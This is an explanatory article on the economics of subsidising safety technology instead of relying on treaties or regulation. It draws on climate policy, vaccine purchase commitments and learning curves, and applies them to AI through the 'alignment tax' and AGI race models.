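# Subsidising safety technology when regulation and treaties are hard to achieve

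## What does it mean to subsidise safety instead of agreeing on it?

Many technologies come in a safer and a more dangerous version, and the dangerous one is often cheaper. A government that wants people to use the safer one can ban the other, or agree with other governments to limit it. It can also spend public money on research, tax credits or purchases until the safer version is cheap enough that companies and countries choose it for their own reasons. Such spending is a form of innovation policy, meaning public action that changes which technologies people develop and what those technologies cost. Coordination, by contrast, means that several actors bind themselves to the same restraint by treaty, regulation or industry agreement. Much of the experience with both comes from climate policy, and since 2025 several writers have proposed subsidies to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence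 (AI).

### Why restraint is hard to get

Suppose ten factories in one valley each have a coal-fired boiler. The smoke from each chimney does £30,000 of damage a year to each of the ten owners, including the polluter, and a filter to stop it costs £100,000 a year. One filter prevents £300,000 of damage, but the owner who buys it gets back only £30,000. The other £270,000 is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Clean air in the valley is a public good, because everyone there breathes it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Even if nine owners fit filters, the tenth does best by refusing, because that owner saves £100,000 and suffers only £30,000 of damage from the one chimney still smoking. Economists call this free riding. All ten owners face the same incentive, so nobody buys a filter, although each of them would be £200,000 a year better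 off if every chimney had one.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) finds the same problem among countries that emit greenhouse gases. A country that cuts its emissions alone bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. After a 1988 conference in Toronto, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their emissions by a fifth by 2005, but none of them did.

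Countries can sign a treaty, just as the factory owners could sign a contract. Whoever drafts the agreement has to get everyone to join, check that members do what they promised, and punish those who do not. Getting everyone to join is hard because a country that stays out still benefits from the emissions cuts that others make, and may attract heavy industry that leaves those countries. A country that signs may still break its promises. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its limit.

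Punishment requires a credible threat. Barrett gives an example from trade of one that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, chosen with the next presidential election in mind, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But the country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

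Barrett adds that members also have to promise something substantial, which makes all of this harder. By 2008 almost every country had joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and all of them complied, because it did not require any of them to cut emissions. Stiffer penalties for breaking a treaty may simply lead governments to ask for looser limits.

A national legislature can bind every firm in its country and enforce the law through existing inspectors and courts, which treaty drafters cannot do. But the law covers few firms abroad, and lawmakers who worry about foreign competition have a reason to regulate their own firms lightly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, see this incentive as a weakness of national AI regulation in particular, since countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals.

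### Lowering the price instead

Suppose now that public research brings the price of the filter down from £100,000 a year to £25,000. Each owner gains £5,000 by fitting one, whatever the other nine do. They need no agreement, inspectors or fines. Fitting filters has become self-enforcing, meaning that each owner continues because they would lose money by stopping. The government could get the same result by paying each owner £75,000 a year towards the old filter, but owners would keep using it only while the payments continued. If research lowers the price permanently, they will keep using filters without further payments.

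Somebody still has to pay for the research, and countries can free ride on that too. The results of basic research are themselves a global public good, as Barrett points out, so each country would rather another paid. The problem is smaller than with emissions in one respect, because one willing government can fund a discovery that everyone uses but cannot cut everyone's emissions.

How well a subsidy works depends largely on the kind of safety technology it buys. A safer substitute replaces the dangerous technology, as solar power replaces coal. An added safeguard leaves the dangerous technology in place and reduces the harm, as a filter does on a chimney. Even a factory owner who cares nothing about smoke will switch to a solar-powered boiler once it makes steam for less than coal does. A filter makes no steam, so the owner gains from buying one only if it costs less than the owner's share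 of the damage it prevents, and that share is close to nothing in a valley with a thousand factories.

Barrett makes a similar distinction between two energy technologies. Countries already invest in nuclear fusion because a working reactor would give them electricity as well as a cleaner atmosphere. They have less incentive to fund carbon capture, which traps the carbon dioxide from a power station and stores it underground, because its value depends on whether they have some other reason to cut emissions. The United States launched a capture project called FutureGen in 2003, chose a site in December 2007 and cancelled the project a month later, ostensibly because the cost had risen from $1 billion to $1.8 billion.

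Some safeguards do sell. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) holds up the car seat belt as a model for AI. Ford offered belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from them. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let its competitors use the design, and built a worldwide reputation on safety. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, while a chimney filter mostly protects people other than its buyer. Even with a free design available, American law did not require seat belts in new cars for another nine years, and wearing a three-point belt took decades to become normal. The example therefore supports the claim that safety can be good business more strongly than the claim that a good, cheap safeguard spreads everywhere on its own.

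### The safety tax

In AI, a safety subsidy is meant to lower the "safety tax", which is the money, speed or performance a developer gives up by building the safe version of a system instead of the unsafe one. It is not a government tax. Jensen and colleagues take the term from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Christiano uses it to mean what a developer gives up by deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Many writers call it the "alignment tax".

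markovial and Dakara, two contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research in this field, mark out the ends of the scale. At "No Tax" the aligned system performs as well as the other, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At "Max Tax" alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

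Jensen and colleagues turn the idea into a formula for how much safety a developer gets:

*s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)*

Here *s* stands for the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, *X* for the computing power it uses for safety, and *p* for the performance of its system. *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is. *θ* measures the size of the safety tax, which is how quickly safety falls as performance rises. If *θ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, a developer that doubles its system's performance halves the odds of a safe outcome, and has to use four times as much computing power for safety to restore them. If *θ* is zero, better performance does not reduce safety. *θ* can also be negative, when only safe products perform well in the market. For example, few people would buy a driverless car that crashed, however well it drove otherwise.

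According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate so that they all pay. The other is to reduce it, through research that makes capable systems easier to align. Treaties and regulations are ways to get the tax paid, while research funding is a way to reduce it. A tax credit for safety work combines the two approaches. It lowers the developer's bill immediately, but the work itself costs as much as before, at least until the credit leads to cheaper methods. Money also does not cover every part of the alignment tax. A grant can pay for engineers and chips, but it cannot easily make up for a three-month delay when a rival is three weeks behind.

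### The argument for subsidies in AI

In *Racing to Safety*, an article on tax policy, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) describe a worldwide externality in which AI companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while society at large bears the gravest risks, such as widespread failures or a loss of human control. They write that the companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Rules that would make companies bear those risks are largely unavailable in the United States, because politicians think they would handicap only American firms in a race with China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think tax incentives avoid this objection because they make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

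Arbel extends the case from tax credits to government purchasing and public honours, which do not require any senator to defend a restriction on American companies. A year earlier, in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) urged governments to sharply increase funding for alignment research while stricter measures remained politically unachievable. Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, partly blamed public inattention for the lack of political support. In a 2024 survey, 75 per cent of American adults preferred safe development to a race for first place, but too few of them cared enough to put the matter on the political agenda. Some researchers who build tools for testing AI systems similarly urge fellow engineers to make measurement and oversight cheap, because officials cannot enforce a standard that nobody can measure.

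All of these proposals depend on judgements about what is politically possible, and such judgements go out of date. In March 2025, Fox could describe the public as asleep on AI. By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading companies were asking governments to help them slow down.

### The argument for a common limit

The opposing view is that a subsidy makes safety cheaper but does not reduce the reward for winning the race, so a developer that fears losing still has a strong reason to hurry. On this view, only a limit that binds all competitors at once removes that reason.

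*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) formalises the argument. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though the chance of catastrophe makes winning a bad bet. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Firms in that position can sincerely want a rule that slows all of them and still refuse to slow down alone.

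People in the industry describe their situation in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate, shared pace. Leo Gao, a signatory on OpenAI's technical staff, went further in a remark quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026): "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

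The chief executive of Anthropic, another leading developer, came to a similar conclusion after years of trying to make companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of their systems' capabilities so that prevention could keep up. This counts against relying on incentives alone, since Anthropic had more practice than most in treating safety as a selling point. But Amodei is an interested party. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf agrees that commercial rivalry makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and wants public rules, which reward some uses of a technology and punish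 others.

A shared limit faces the same problems as any treaty, as its supporters acknowledge. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a shared pace. In passages reproduced in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei accepts that laws take time and that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. His November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation.

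Few people on either side reject the other side's approach. Arbel expects rewards to make later mandates more effective, and Amodei wants to use the time a slowdown provides for alignment research. The two sides disagree about whether making safety cheaper can be enough without a limit.

### What the choice turns on

What a subsidy can achieve depends partly on how far technical work can lower the safety tax. If safe systems can match unsafe ones, a subsidy may only have to speed up a change that companies would welcome. If the tax stays high, no affordable grant will cover it. Fox allows that aligning very advanced systems may be impossible, but argues that a large research effort would at least let policymakers find out whether it is possible.

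It also matters whether everyone has to adopt the safer option. With coal, each power station that closes helps a little, and a few that stay open do limited damage. With AI, a single holdout may be enough to cause a disaster. If nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one, a tenth has a 50 per cent chance, and the risks are independent, the overall chance of disaster is about 54 per cent. Almost all of that risk comes from the one developer that the subsidy did not persuade.

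If subsidised technology lets a company reach the same level of safety with half the effort, the company may keep its effort constant and become safer, or it may use the saved effort to develop faster. Jensen and colleagues find in their model that cheaper computing power for a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers overall safety. That subsidy pays for performance as well as safety, so the result does not apply directly to money reserved for safety work, but it is a reason not to assume that subsidising careful developers always improves safety.

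There may also be little time. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI systems reach critical levels of capability. That is short for a treaty, and for a subsidy programme that has to fund research, wait for results and bring down prices. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but its limits did not apply until 2008.

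## How does public money make a technology cheaper, and is a subsidy enough on its own?

A technology gets cheaper when somebody pays for research, builds the first full-size versions, or produces enough of it to learn from mistakes. Companies do all of this when they expect to profit. With safety technology, they often expect to capture only a small part of the benefit, so governments use subsidies to make up some of the difference.

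### Why companies invest too little

Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, attribute the shortfall to two problems that make each other worse. One is the externality that stops factory owners from buying filters, which also leaves inventors with little reason to design them. The other, which affects all kinds of research, is what economists call a knowledge spillover, the benefit that others get from an innovator's research without paying for it. Rivals study and imitate new products, patents protect only part of the idea, and competition pushes the price below what the product is worth to its buyers.

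Much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (Popp, 2006) cites studies that typically put society's return on additional research at 30 to 50 per cent, while estimates of the return to private investors range from 7 to 15 per cent. Companies choose projects based on their own return, so they turn down some that would be worth the money for society as a whole.

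Suppose a filter maker could spend £1 million on a new design worth £3 million to factory owners, but imitators and price competition would leave the company only £800,000. It would lose money, so it would not start. A research grant of £300,000 would make the project profitable. But the design is worth £3 million only if factory owners have a reason to buy filters. A tax on smoke would give them one, though imitators would still reduce the inventor's earnings. Jaffe and his co-authors therefore want governments to both price pollution and support research.

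Good technology can also spread slowly after it is invented. The first buyers take a risk, and later buyers learn from their experience without taking that risk. When a landlord pays to insulate a building, the tenant gets the lower heating bill. Investors know less about an unproven device than its inventor does, so they charge more to fund it or refuse to lend.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

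Push subsidies, such as grants and research tax credits, pay for research whether or not it succeeds, while pull subsidies, such as prizes, guaranteed prices and purchase commitments, pay for results or sales. Push subsidies suit the early stages, when nobody can yet describe the product well enough to promise to buy it.

Basic research may be useful in so many fields that no company can collect more than a fraction of its value. Governments therefore carry it out themselves or pay universities to do it, as the United States does for energy at national laboratories such as Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge. For research closer to the market, companies usually know better than officials which ideas will sell, so Jaffe and colleagues see an advantage in tax credits and matching grants, which let the company choose the project. Tax credits are also the main instrument that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel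 propose for AI safety.

Training scientists takes years, so unless the government also pays for training, part of a sudden increase in research funding goes into higher salaries for existing scientists rather than more research. Many projects also fail. Jaffe and his co-authors cite research that found enormous waste in two American programmes of the 1970s, one for breeder reactors, which produce nuclear fuel as they run, and one for synthetic fuels. The solar-cell programme of the same years brought significant benefits. When the National Research Council reviewed two decades of American energy research in 2001, it found only a handful of highly valuable programmes, but their benefits justified the cost of the whole portfolio. The successful programmes tended to involve many companies rather than a single contractor.

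Somebody has to build the first full-size plant before a technology can move from the laboratory to the market. It is expensive, it may not work, and competitors learn from it either way. FutureGen, the cancelled American carbon-capture project, was meant to be such a plant. Laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022 provided $19.3 billion for clean-energy demonstrations, according to figures in Armitage, Bakhtian and Jaffe (2023), *Innovation Market Failures and the Design of New Climate Policy Instruments*. Competitors can also learn commercial lessons at this stage. SolarCity, an American installer, found that households would lease solar panels that they could not afford to buy outright. Other installers copied the idea, and by 2014 leasing accounted for 72 per cent of the residential market, but SolarCity held only half of that share.

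Once a product is on sale, a government can buy it or give other buyers a tax credit. These pull subsidies often pay for purchases that people would have made anyway. Suppose 1,000 people claim a £500 credit for an efficient boiler and 700 of them would have bought one without it. The government has paid £500,000 for 300 extra boilers, or about £1,667 each. Additionality is economists' term for the part of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. It tends to be higher for new and expensive products, which few people buy without help.

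Officials also have to decide how narrowly to target the money. Funding a single design lowers its cost faster, but may entrench it and keep a better one out of the market. Funding every design that meets a given standard avoids this risk but slows progress on each.

### A purchase commitment for vaccines

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other diseases. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries could not afford it, and it did not cover all the strains common there. Vaccines that covered those strains were in late-stage trials.

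Once a company has built a factory to supply vaccines to poor countries, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose, so that the company never recovers its investment. A company that expects this builds a small factory or none. An advance market commitment is meant to solve this "hold-up" problem. Before the company invests, donors promise to add a fixed sum to the price of a vaccine that meets their standard. In return, the company agrees to keep its own price low.

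In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a trial of the idea, which began in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the terms, describe them in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). A manufacturer had to promise to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. The donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, and each manufacturer received a share of the fund equal to its share of that total. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the total, and so each secured $225 million. The fund paid this out as an extra $3.50 a dose, doubling the price for roughly the first fifth of the doses in each contract.

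Tying the money to capacity was important. If the fund had paid a bonus on every dose until it ran out, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected all of it, and a bigger factory would only have brought the money in sooner.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying enough for 50 million children a year. Kremer and his co-authors estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that this measures the value of the vaccine rather than of the advance commitment, because nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in much the same period without an advance commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. Kremer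 and his co-authors calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had grown at the rotavirus pace.

A final evaluation published by Gavi concludes that the commitment increased supply and probably raised coverage above what other vaccines achieved. But this vaccine may also have spread faster because governments wanted it more. The evaluation considers it plausible that demand would have been high without the commitment, given how many children the disease was killing.

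The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected mainly to who received the money. According to MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), 82 per cent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only two manufacturers until December 2019. Supply still fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine. MSF also thinks donors could have agreed a lower price if they had known more about the companies' costs.

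Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest one a company would accept, which may be well above the cost of making a dose. A company may fear, for instance, that richer countries will demand the same discount. If the offer is too low, the supplier may refuse and lives may be lost. On one set of assumptions, they find that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower offer carried only a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. But both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of them would probably have joined for less. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply ten million doses a year at $2 each.

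When it announced that agreement, Gavi (2020) claimed that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do". But its evaluators later conducted 71 interviews and found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines. They found that it encouraged manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs, but judged it relatively ineffective at making companies compete on price.

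The scheme is therefore decent evidence that a pull subsidy can expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but poor evidence that it can lead to the invention of one that is far from ready. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds, in a formal model, that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. The donor mainly has to get factories built if a vaccine is nearly ready, but if it hasn't been invented yet, the donor has to reward research without knowing which approach will work and write a standard for a product that does not exist.

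### How production lowers cost

A pull subsidy can also reduce what a product costs to make. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This regularity is the experience curve:

*C(x) = C₀ · x^(−b)*

*C₀* is the initial cost of a unit, *x* is cumulative output as a multiple of its initial level, and *b* measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling reduces cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate. A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

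Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a safe device, which now costs £100, while its dangerous rival costs £30. If the safe device's cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles, it costs £80 after one doubling and £64 after two. It reaches £30 after about 5.4 doublings, when manufacturers have made about 42,000 units. If the government pays the difference between the two costs on every unit until then, it spends about £480,000. After that, buyers choose the safe device without a subsidy, and its cost continues to fall. If production continues, by about the 128,000th unit their total savings compared with buying the rival at £30 exceed what the government spent, ignoring interest.

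The bill depends heavily on the assumptions. In each case below, the device starts at £100 with 1,000 units already made.

| Learning rate | Cost of the rival | Units made before costs match | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £30 | 42,000 | £480,000 |
| 20% | £20 | 148,000 | £1.3 million |
| 10% | £30 | 2.75 million | £14.7 million |

A government that expects a learning rate of 20 per cent and gets 10 per cent will pay about thirty times as much as it planned. Makers of the competing technology can also raise the subsidy bill by cutting their own costs.

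All of this assumes that production causes the cost to fall, and a smooth experience curve does not prove that it does. Suppose sales of the device double every two years, while university research lowers its cost by 10.6 per cent a year regardless of how many units anyone makes. Cost then falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, which fits a 20 per cent learning rate, but a government that paid for twice as many units would get no extra fall in cost. Falling costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which production rose for reasons unrelated to cost, or records of how individual firms' costs changed as they and their competitors gained experience.

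Even when experience lowers a technology's costs, a subsidy is not always justified. A company that expects its own experience to lower its costs already has a reason to sell at a loss for a while, as an investment. The argument for public money is stronger when competitors also learn from the company's production. Armitage and colleagues report that how much they learn varies by industry. One study found that learning between firms had greatly reduced costs in offshore wind, while another found very little such learning in solar panel installation.

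### A subsidy compared with a price on the harm

A research subsidy can make a technology cheaper without making it cheap enough for anyone to buy. In the valley of ten factories from the previous section, suppose research cuts the price of a filter from £100,000 a year to £40,000. The filter still costs more than the £30,000 of damage it spares its owner, so nobody buys one and the air stays as dirty as before.

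Suppose the government instead charges £270,000 a year for each unfiltered chimney, which is the damage its smoke does to the other nine owners. All ten owners then fit filters, even at the old price. If the government also funds the research, all ten still fit them, and each saves £60,000 a year because the research has made filters cheaper.

Popp reaches much the same result for the global climate. His model covers the world economy in ten-year steps for 350 years from 1995. In the model, burning fossil fuel produces income but also warms the atmosphere, which reduces later income. Research can make energy use more efficient or carbon-free energy cheaper. Popp compares a carbon tax, research subsidies and the two together, each set at the level that does most for human welfare.

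He assumes that research is worth four times as much to society as the same investment in buildings and machines. This strengthens the case for subsidising research, but it also means that society loses more when a subsidy displaces other research. If each new dollar for energy research displaces fifty cents of other research by drawing scientists away, the economy loses the equivalent of two dollars of ordinary investment. A government that ignores this loss and sets the subsidy too high can leave the economy worse off.

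In these simulations, the carbon tax alone achieved 95 per cent of the welfare gain from using both policies, while research subsidies alone achieved 11 per cent. The subsidies greatly increased climate-friendly research, but this had little effect on the climate because users had no new reason to adopt the results. When Popp added subsidies to the tax, emissions barely changed, and most of the benefit came from lower costs.

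In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) compare a wider range of policies using a model of American electricity. Power companies burn coal or gas, while a separate industry produces renewable power. Research and production experience in the first of two stages make renewable power cheaper in the second, and some of each firm's new knowledge spills over to others. Fischer and Newell compare the cost of achieving the same moderate cut in emissions with each of six policies. The cheapest was a price on emissions, followed by a limit on average emissions per unit of electricity, a tax on fossil-fuel power, a required share of renewables, a subsidy for producing renewable power and, as the most expensive, a subsidy for renewable research.

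The research subsidy did so badly partly because of timing. It displaces almost no coal or gas until the new technology is ready, so nearly all of the emissions cut has to come in the second stage. The government has to fund a great deal of research to make up for the cheap reductions it passed over in the first stage.

A subsidy also adds a clean option without making the dirty one less attractive. Suppose a region uses 100 units of electricity, 60 from coal and 40 from gas. Coal emits a tonne of carbon dioxide per unit and gas half a tonne, so emissions total 80 tonnes. A subsidy then adds 20 units of wind power, which makes electricity cheaper, and people use 105 units. If gas costs more than coal, wind replaces gas first, leaving 60 units of coal and 25 of gas. Emissions fall to 72.5 tonnes, a cut of 9 per cent, although wind now supplies 19 per cent of the electricity. A price on emissions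 could achieve a larger cut with no wind power. If it led companies to switch 20 units from coal to gas and customers to use 5 fewer units of coal power, the region would use 35 units of coal and 60 of gas. Emissions would fall to 65 tonnes, a cut of 19 per cent.

In Fischer and Newell's model, the best combination of policies still includes subsidies for research and early production, and it cuts emissions at a significantly lower cost than any single policy. They studied small improvements to existing technology over the short to medium term, and they say research policy probably matters more where deep cuts require a breakthrough. Both models predate most of the fall in the price of solar power.

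### When a temporary subsidy has a permanent effect

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012) gives a reason to expect more from research subsidies. In its model, scientists choose to improve either a clean technology or a dirty one, depending on which is more profitable. Each discovery builds on earlier ones in the same field. If the dirty technology starts ahead, it has the larger market, so scientists work on it and it moves further ahead. Without government intervention, the economy keeps polluting until the environment collapses.

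Leaving out some smaller terms, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is:

*R = (1 + q) · (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))*

*A_c* and *A_d* are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, *q* is the subsidy per pound of profit from clean research, and *α* is the share of machines in the cost of production. *ε* measures how readily buyers switch between the two goods. If *ε* is 3, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of the clean good raises its use relative to the dirty good by about 3 per cent.

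If *ε* is 3, *α* is one third and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, *R* is about 0.4 without a subsidy, so clean research earns 40 per cent of what dirty research does. The government has to add a little over £1.50 to each pound of profit from clean research to get scientists to switch. As they improve the clean technology, it catches up and the necessary subsidy shrinks. Once it is ahead, scientists stay with it for their own profit, and the government can stop paying the subsidy.

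This depends on how closely the clean good can replace the dirty one. If *ε* is above 1 but below 1/(1 − *α*), which is 1.5 in the example, a temporary subsidy still permanently shifts research to the clean good. But as the economy grows, it uses more of the dirty good as well as the clean one, so pollution keeps rising and only a permanent policy can stop it. Solar and coal power are close substitutes as long as customers can get electricity when they need it. A chimney filter does not replace coal, so the model gives no reason to expect a temporary subsidy for filters to have a lasting effect.

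Acemoglu and his co-authors also recommend more than a subsidy. Their best policy combines a research subsidy, to redirect scientists, with a carbon tax, to limit pollution while the clean technology catches up. If the tax had to serve both purposes, it would need to be much higher than pollution alone justifies. They also find that waiting is expensive, because the dirty technology keeps improving, leaving the clean one further behind.

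Popp's results differ largely because he assumes that discoveries in a field get harder to make as knowledge accumulates. Acemoglu and his co-authors instead assume that each discovery raises productivity by the same percentage as the last, so in their model a field that gets ahead can stay ahead. Which assumption is more accurate may depend on the technology.

### If a price on the harm is politically impossible

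Economists who rank policies by cost usually assume that a government can choose any of them. Jaffe and colleagues consider a price on emissions the most efficient single climate policy, but they noted in 2004 that the United States and much of the world had put off serious action of that kind. They argued that a government in that situation is justified in subsidising technology as long as the benefits exceed the costs, even if a tax would have been cheaper.

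They also explain why politicians find subsidies easier. The benefits go to a few companies, which notice them and lobby for them, while the cost is spread thinly over all taxpayers. A grant also pays out now, so companies do not have to trust a promise about the future. A government could in theory encourage research by announcing a high carbon tax that starts in twenty years, but companies have little reason to believe it. Fischer and Newell add that once the research has succeeded, a later government may no longer want such a high tax.

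American climate policy later supported much of the political argument. After only limited attempts to put a price on carbon, Congress passed large subsidies in 2021 and 2022. Besides the demonstration money, Armitage and colleagues count $27 billion for green banks, which lend to clean-energy projects, and authority to guarantee $350 billion of loans. But subsidies that are easier to pass can still be cut back, and in July 2025 Congress moved up the end dates for many of the 2022 law's clean-energy tax credits.

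Fischer and Newell write that if even a modest price on emissions is politically impossible, a research subsidy alone is not the next best policy, and the cost of doing without the price is likely to be large. They rank four other policies between the emissions price and the research subsidy. Three put a tax or an obligation on power companies, so opponents of a carbon price may block those too. The fourth, a subsidy for producing renewable power, imposes no such burden and starts to displace fossil fuel as soon as the first plants open.

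## When does a cheaper technology make an agreement unnecessary?

A safe technology can become much cheaper and still cost too much for any country to adopt alone. Suppose ten countries can each replace a dangerous technology with a safe one. Adopting it costs a country *c* and gives each of the ten, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. If *c* is 4, a country that adopts alone pays 4, receives 1 and loses 3. If all ten adopt, each pays 4, receives 10 and gains 6. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 3 if it does not adopt, so none adopts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

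Now suppose that research costing 5 would cut *c* to 0.8. Each country then gains 0.2 from its own adoption, whatever the others do, so adoption is self-enforcing. All ten adopt, and each ends up 9.2 better off. A country that paid for all the research itself would still gain 4.2, so one willing government is enough, although each would rather another paid.

If the research costs 30, no country will fund it alone. At least four have to share the cost, because three would pay 10 each and lose 0.8, while four would pay 7.5 each and gain 1.7. The four governments need an agreement, but it only has to cover their payments, since nobody has to make the ten countries adopt the result.

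A smaller breakthrough may not lead any country to adopt the technology. If research cuts *c* from 4 to 1.5, a country that adopts it alone still loses 0.5, so none will do so without a further subsidy or an agreement. The lower cost may make the subsidy affordable, however. One country could pay the other nine slightly more than 0.5 each to adopt, which would cost it about 4.5 and bring it a benefit of 9. When *c* was 4, it would have had to pay them 27. But the nine can see how much the payer gains, so they may ask for more.

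In general, suppose there are *N* countries and each adoption gives every country a benefit of *b*. Countries adopt unaided if the cost *c* is below *b*. If *c* is between *b* and *N* · *b*, all would gain if all adopted, but none adopts alone. If *c* is above *N* · *b*, the technology is not worth adopting. In the example, *b* is 1 and *N* · *b* is 10, so research makes an agreement on adoption unnecessary only if it brings the cost below 1.

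### What a treaty can do while the cost is too high

Between the two limits, countries can try to agree. Economists often test a treaty by asking whether any member would gain by leaving and whether any outsider would gain by joining. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) applies this test to climate treaties when machines can take carbon dioxide out of the air at a constant cost per tonne. Its model has the same structure as the ten-country example.

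Treaty members decide together, so they adopt if their combined benefit covers the cost. At a cost of 1.5, two members are enough. Each receives 2, pays 1.5 and gains 0.5, while the eight outsiders gain 2 each and pay nothing. If one member left, the other would stop adopting, so neither leaves. A third country would gain 1.5 by joining but already gains 2 by staying out, so the treaty stops at two members.

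| Cost of adopting | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 60 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

The number of treaty members is roughly the cost divided by the benefit (at a cost of exactly 4, the four members only break even). Nearly everyone joins when the technology is so expensive that adopting it gains little, but almost everyone stays out when there is a lot to gain.

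A partial fall in cost can therefore make a treaty less effective. When the cost drops from 4 to 1.5, the treaty loses half its members and the total gain falls from 24 to 17. In Barrett's simulations of a hundred countries, lowering the cost from 79.5 to 19.5 times a country's own benefit also reduces the number of signatories, from 80 to 20. The total gain falls slightly, from 16,400 to 16,100, although the gain from full participation almost quadruples.

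Treaties on ordinary emissions cuts do even worse in this model. Each further tonne costs more to cut than the last, and only three countries stay in the treaty, however many countries there are in total. With a hundred countries, the three raise total cuts from 100 units to 106, whereas full cooperation would produce 10,000. Barrett does not take the number three literally. More countries may join if the treaty requires less of each, but total emissions still change little.

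Barrett's *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) asks whether countries would do better to agree on technology instead, with one agreement to fund research on a breakthrough and another to adopt it. According to Rubio's summary in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (2015), membership can be larger, but only when the agreement does not make countries substantially better off. Research does not solve the problem in Barrett's model because it makes the technology available without lowering the cost of adopting it, which is higher than any country's own benefit.

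### Technologies that get cheaper as they spread

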